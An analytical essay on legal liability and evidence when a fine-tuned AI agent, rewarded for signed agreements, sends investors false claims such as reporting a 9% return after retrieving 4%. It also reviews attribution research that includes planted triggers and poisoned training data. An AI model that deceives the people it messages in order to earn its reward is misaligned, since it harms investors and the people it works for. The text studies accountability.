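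In version two, the deployer's system includes a model that another company trained, just as Empower's included other companies' recruiters. The deployer doesn't know the error rates or the reward, and the service can run without that knowledge. If the fine-tuner had promised a truthful model, the deployer would have a decent argument that the false messages were a mistake. The deployer could still be found reckless, because it chose to check nothing.

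The fine-tuner and the developer didn't run the investor service, so a claimant would probably have to treat them as accessories. That would be difficult, because Gageler and Jagot agreed in *Productivity Partners* with an earlier decision that an accessory to a misleading statement must know it was false. Short of wilful blindness, it isn't enough to know facts from which one could work that out. The fine-tuner and the developer don't know even those facts about the 9% message.

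On the original facts, no company is liable for failure to prevent fraud in either version. C might suspect that some messages are wrong, but fraud also requires dishonesty, and nobody in the example is dishonest. The failure to test or check is obvious, but there was no fraud for any company to prevent.

Now suppose B commits fraud by setting a reward that B expects will lead the agent to lie to investors. B intends the fraud to benefit B's employer and, in version two, the deployer as well.

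| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Systems intentionality, original facts | Recklessness is likely, intent to deceive is doubtful | Recklessness by the deployer is possible, and the other two companies are probably not liable |
| Failure to prevent fraud, original facts | Not guilty | No company is guilty |
| Failure to prevent fraud, B dishonest | Guilty if large, unless it had reasonable procedures | The fine-tuner is guilty on the same terms, and the deployer only if B was working for it or on its behalf |

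If a large deployer buys a finished model from a ten-person fine-tuner, there may therefore be nobody to prosecute for failing to prevent B's fraud. The fine-tuner is too small for the offence to apply to it, and B may have provided a service to the deployer but not on its behalf. If the deployer had hired B directly, it would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable, and it would struggle to explain why they didn't include reading any of the messages.

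## Reconstructing who knew what along the pipeline

The investor-messages example states what A, B, C and D knew. In a real case, an investigator would have to prove what each of them knew and when they learned it, mostly from records that three companies kept for other reasons.

### What the records can prove

At least three dates matter for a document: when someone wrote it, when it reached a particular person, and when that person read it. Only the third shows what the person knew, and it is usually the hardest to find. Replies and file-access records can help. Someone who answers "11% seems high" has clearly read the figure, but a record that C opened a 90-page file for eight seconds is almost no evidence of what C knew.

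A's evaluation report is good evidence that A knew both error rates by the day A finished the report. The investigator would still have to check that A tested the same version of the model that B later trained. Comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, would show whether the versions match. If A tested an older version, A could only guess how the newer one would behave.

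For B, the investigator would start with the training objective and the history of changes to the code, which show who set the reward and when. Engineers can set the dates on their own changes, so the server's record of receiving them is more reliable. Code reviews may reveal more about what people were thinking. If a reviewer asked "won't this teach it to exaggerate?" and B replied, both had thought about the danger. An approval with no comments proves little, because a busy reviewer may have barely looked.

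A risk sign-off shows who accepted a risk and when, but it covers only the risk described on the form. If C signed off on "occasional inaccuracies", C knew that some messages might be wrong, but the sign-off doesn't show that C knew about 550 wrong messages a month.

Model cards and contracts show what the companies told each other or had a right to ask for. A clause that makes the deployer responsible for testing proves that somebody at the deployer agreed to it, but that person may have been a lawyer who never spoke to C. Developers also revise model cards, so the investigator would need the version that was online before launch.

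An incident ticket is much better evidence of notice because it usually records the date, the specific problem and who dealt with it. But it can't show what anyone knew before the complaint arrived.

Agent logs are the most detailed record of what happened, but they are often the least useful source for establishing what any person knew. Some include the model's written reasoning, but *Operationalising Extended Cognition* warns that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributed to the model's decision. The investigator might learn more from employees' queries in the company's own search tools. If C searched for "agent false claims" the night before launch, C probably suspected a problem.

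Mukherjee and Chang compare an AI system's risk logs to the internal documents that American courts accept in product liability cases. In one such case, a court allowed a manufacturer's own study of breast implant risks as evidence that the company had notice of them. The comparison is fair when engineers have read the logs, but weaker when software wrote a warning to a file that nobody opened, because people had at least written the implant study.

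In version two, the investigator's file might look like this. The dates and the complaint are invented.

| Date | Record and company | What it would help prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A's evaluation report (developer) | A knew the 2% and 11% error rates | B or C knew them |
| 20 April | B's change to the training code (fine-tuner) | B chose signed agreements as the reward | B expected false claims |
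| 11 May | C's launch approval, with 5,000 messages a month and no review (deployer) | C chose to send the messages unchecked | C knew how many would be false |
| 1 June | D's accounts (deployer) | D knew the fund had returned 4% | D knew what the agent told investors |
| 9 June | Agent log: the agent finds 4% and writes 9% (deployer) | The message was false, and the agent had retrieved the right figure | Any person knew about the message |
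| 16 June | Investor's complaint (deployer) | The employee who handled it learned about the message | Anyone knew before 16 June |

By 11 May, someone with all three companies' files could have calculated the 550 figure, but nothing here shows that anyone had all of them. The complaint would matter only for later messages, and only if the employee told C about it and C left the agent running.

The file also lacks proof that B's training caused the 9% message.

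### Finding the training stage responsible

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the difference between how the finished model behaves and how it would have behaved without that stage. The most direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without it.

The investigator wouldn't need to do that for B's stage, because B's training came last and the model without it is the one the developer supplied. The investigator could compare the two models on the same investor tasks. Suppose the original makes false claims in 2% of messages and B's version in 11%. If B's training only added false claims and never removed any, then 9 out of every 11 false messages, or about 82%, would not have been false without it. That is more than the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court, though nobody could say for certain whether the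 9% message was one of those 9.

Earlier stages are harder to isolate because later stages build on them and retraining a large model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating how the effect of each update carries through all the later ones. They checked their estimates by retraining small models. For a language model that identified toxic comments, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the stage, but for a model that classified photographs of faces it fell as low as 0.55.

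Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the method's error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after a stage begins, so pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. The method also needs a detailed record of the training run, which a developer may not have kept. Zhang and colleagues leave its use on large models as an open question. They found that it was worse at detecting poisoned data when they spread that data evenly through training, as a careful saboteur would.

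An investigator might also want to find the particular examples that taught the model to make things up. B's training probably used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that researchers have barely tested whether existing methods can trace a behaviour to particular rollouts when the model learns as it goes. In its experiment, which planted a hidden trigger in the training, an apparent signal of the planted behaviour could instead come from how fluent the text was.

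*Traceprop* (2026) found almost no signal, with any method it tried, after fine-tuning a pretrained model on a task the model could already partly do. B's model could easily be such a case, since a general model can write a persuasive message before fine-tuning.

Being refused access to a fine-tuned model may hinder an investigator less than one would expect. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), scores calculated from GPT-2 before fine-tuning predicted the influence of training examples slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and choosing useful training data is easier than explaining why a model lied.

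A simpler approach is to compare saved copies of the model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) followed the same failures through successive copies of an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to them. Those contributions shifted most while the model was learning from example answers, and less during later reinforcement learning. An investigator could run the same truthfulness test on every copy B saved to see when the error rate began to rise.

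That would show when the change happened without fully explaining it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, treats attribution scores as hypotheses and tests them by changing the training data and retraining. Even a confirmed cause isn't evidence of a guilty mind, because B could have caused all the extra false claims without suspecting any of them.

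### A score for what a company can find out

Two proposals try to infer a legal state of mind from technical records. The first is *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, by Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney. It starts from the philosophical theory that a person's mind can extend into things like notebooks and phones. Perrier applies this theory to companies and treats knowledge as the ability to establish a fact quickly and reliably.

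Take the proposition that rewarding persuasion raises the model's error rate to 11%. A pipeline, in Perrier's sense, is any procedure the company could use to establish it, such as searching its files, having an AI model summarise the results and then checking the summary. Each of these steps can go wrong. If the errors are independent, the total error is

ε = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error).

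The pipeline's score also depends on its expected cost *T*, usually measured in time, and on a reference time *τ* that somebody has to choose:

*s* = (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*).

The company's score for a proposition, *S*, is the highest score of any pipeline available to the company. The company counts as knowing the proposition if *S* is at least *θ*, a threshold that can vary with the legal context.

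Suppose the deployer has A's report in its files. Its search misses the report 5% of the time, the summary is wrong 4% of the time and the check fails 2% of the time. The total error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.106. If the process takes two seconds and the reference time is ten seconds, the score is 0.894 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.74. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the deployer knows about the 11% rate. With a reference time of five seconds, the score drops to 0.64, which is below the threshold, so the deployer doesn't know about the rate.

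Perrier also defines a firm-wide index, the share of legally important facts that the company is able to know. Each fact φ has a weight *w*(φ) for its importance:

index = (sum of *w*(φ) for facts where *S*(φ) ≥ *θ*(φ)) ÷ (sum of *w*(φ) for all the facts).

To make the scores usable in court, Perrier proposes a "validation certificate" that lists the average cost and a cautious upper limit on each error rate. One way to calculate the limit is to add √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) to the error rate observed in *n* tests, where 1 − δ is the desired confidence level. If a search tool fails in 3 tests out of 100, the 95% limit is about 15%. With 1,000 tests and the same failure rate, it is about 7%. Perrier claims the same confidence for the combined score as for each separate limit, which is slightly too generous because three separate 95% limits guarantee only 85% confidence that all of them hold.

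The table shows how he connects the scores to legal states of mind.

| State of mind | Perrier's test | Difference from existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a pipeline with a high enough certified score | No person has to have read the result |
| Constructive knowledge | A good enough pipeline was available, but the company didn't run it | Fairly small, since courts already consider what reasonable inquiries would have found |
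| Wilful blindness | A very cheap and accurate pipeline was available, and somebody deliberately avoided it | The score doesn't measure whether anyone suspected the fact |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a pipeline despite evidence that it was unreliable, or never validated it | A person must actually have seen the risk |

He would treat a low firm-wide index as evidence of negligence.

Perrier tested the idea on 62 invented documents and two invented companies. LegacyCorp searched the documents by keyword, while ModernCorp searched by meaning and had an OpenAI model check the results. Some of the incriminating documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. The test had four tasks, one for each state of mind in the table, and used a threshold of 0.7.

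ModernCorp scored 0.83 on every task. LegacyCorp scored zero on the tasks for constructive knowledge and wilful blindness because its keywords missed relevant documents. On the other two tasks it found everything it needed, but scored 0.63 and 0.62 because its searches took about six seconds instead of two.

So LegacyCorp didn't "know" facts that it could find, without error, in six seconds. The published scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. If Perrier had chosen one minute, LegacyCorp would have scored about 0.91 on both tasks and passed. Perrier also programmed the company's search to be slow. Whoever sets the reference time and the threshold can therefore decide the case. Perrier leaves the thresholds to future research on regulators' guidance and enforcement.

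He doesn't report the firm-wide index for either company. With equal weights, it would be 1 for ModernCorp and 0 for LegacyCorp, even though LegacyCorp found the right documents in half the tasks.

A more serious problem is that the formula protects LegacyCorp because it bought a poor search tool. Its two zeros mean that it had no pipeline good enough for constructive knowledge. Perrier reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing it with ModernCorp, whose performance he calls easily achievable. That is sensible, but it brings back the argument about what a reasonable company would have done, which the score was supposed to make measurable. A company could also improve its index by adding many unimportant facts that are easy to find, unless someone independent chose the facts and their weights.

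One of Perrier's examples suggests that the score can't do everything he wants. A medical device company runs a reliable safety test on its device, and the device fails. Perrier says this produces a low score, which means the claim of safety is false. But the score depends only on the cost and reliability of the test, so a reliable test should score just as highly whether the device passes or fails.

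The hardest question is whether an organisation knows the contents of a document it has only stored. If the deployer's software summarised A's report and filed the summary, the deployer could have actual knowledge under this test before any employee had read either. English criminal law requires that a person believed the fact, so a prosecutor there could use the score only as evidence of how easily somebody could have found out. The score seems much better suited to negligence cases, where that is often the point in dispute.

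If the developer let the deployer search its evaluation database, the score would include A's results in what the deployer could find. Without that access, even a perfect search of the deployer's files would find only what C and D had put there.

### Reading purpose from design

The second proposal, Mukherjee and Chang's operational agency framework, uses three features of an AI system as proxies for human fault:

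- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. The evidence is whatever the designers trained the system to achieve, such as a reward function or a fine-tuning dataset.
- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. The evidence includes risk scores and warnings that the system generated before it acted.
- **Safety architecture** stands in for the standard of care. The evidence is which safeguards the designers chose, and which feasible ones they left out.

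A causal graph then connects the people, companies and AI systems involved. Each arrow has a label for what happened, such as "design choice", and a heavy, moderate or light weight for how much it matters legally. A single email warning of a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons might justify a heavy one. An AI system can't be liable, so blame is traced back along the arrows to people and companies.

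One of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies is an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. They draw a heavily weighted arrow from Cruise to its driving software. On safety architecture, they point out that Waymo and Mobileye had described systems that stop after a collision or failure. On predictive processing, they argue that the car's sensors had detected the impact and that a pedestrian under a car is an obvious danger after a serious crash.

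This is a reasonable way to organise a claim about defective design, and it directs attention to Cruise instead of the absent driver. But some of the evidence postdates the accident. Mukherjee and Chang call Cruise's constructive knowledge "undeniable" because its investigation after the accident and its recall of 950 cars confirmed the fault. Those show what Cruise knew in November 2023, not what it knew or should have known on the day of the accident. The Mobileye document they cite is from 2024. Mobileye may well have had the same design earlier, but an investigator would need an earlier document to prove it. The sensor readings show what the car detected, but no employee could have read them in time.

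The case study doesn't use or need goal-directedness, because nobody has to prove that Cruise wanted to drag a pedestrian. The framework's legal support is weakest on intent. Mukherjee and Chang base the first proxy largely on the collective knowledge doctrine, which they describe as a way to establish corporate intent, citing *Bank of New England*. But the passage they rely on is about aggregating knowledge, not intent, and later courts have mostly refused to aggregate intent as well.

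A better argument, which they also mention, is that courts often infer a person's intent from what that person knew and did. A reward function can be good evidence of intent if the investigator can identify who chose it and what that person expected it to do. It then supports an ordinary finding about B's intent, without the collective knowledge doctrine.

Some rewards are better evidence of intent than others. In Mukherjee and Chang's view, a reward designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent, while one that maximised user engagement "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. Rewarding signed agreements looks more like rewarding engagement.

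Mukherjee and Chang's second proxy could attribute too much knowledge to a developer. They suggest that a company that trains a model on documents about a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. But developers train large models on a substantial part of the internet, which includes descriptions of nearly every documented fraud. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would have to work out the limits. Without fairly strict limits, every such developer would count as knowing almost everything.

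Companies could game this framework too. If warnings in a log count against a developer, the developer has a reason to stop its system from generating them, although a court could treat their absence as a flaw in the safety architecture. Mukherjee and Chang would also give a developer a strong presumption of reasonableness for documented compliance with industry standards, but improving the documents could cost the developer much less than improving the model.

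They have at least applied their framework to real disputes, while Perrier used invented companies. But they chose the disputes and assigned the weights themselves, often from allegations that no court had yet ruled on. Two experts could easily read the same email and choose different weights, and neither would have an obvious way to show the other was wrong.

In version two, the graph would have arrows to the agent from the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer. This would make it much easier for a jury to understand how the companies together caused the false messages, but it could also mislead the jury about what each company knew. Mukherjee and Chang give an arrow more weight when the harm was foreseeable from the system's "known or knowable" capabilities, and A's report makes the 11% rate look very knowable. If the jury gave B's arrow more weight because of that report, it would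 be holding B responsible for a document that the developer never shared.

A court could reduce this danger by dating every arrow and considering only what the person involved had seen by that date. On 20 April, B had not seen A's results but could have run a truthfulness test, so the arrow might still be heavy in a negligence claim. In a prosecution that required knowledge or recklessness, it should be light unless the investigator found other evidence, such as a reply from B in that code review.
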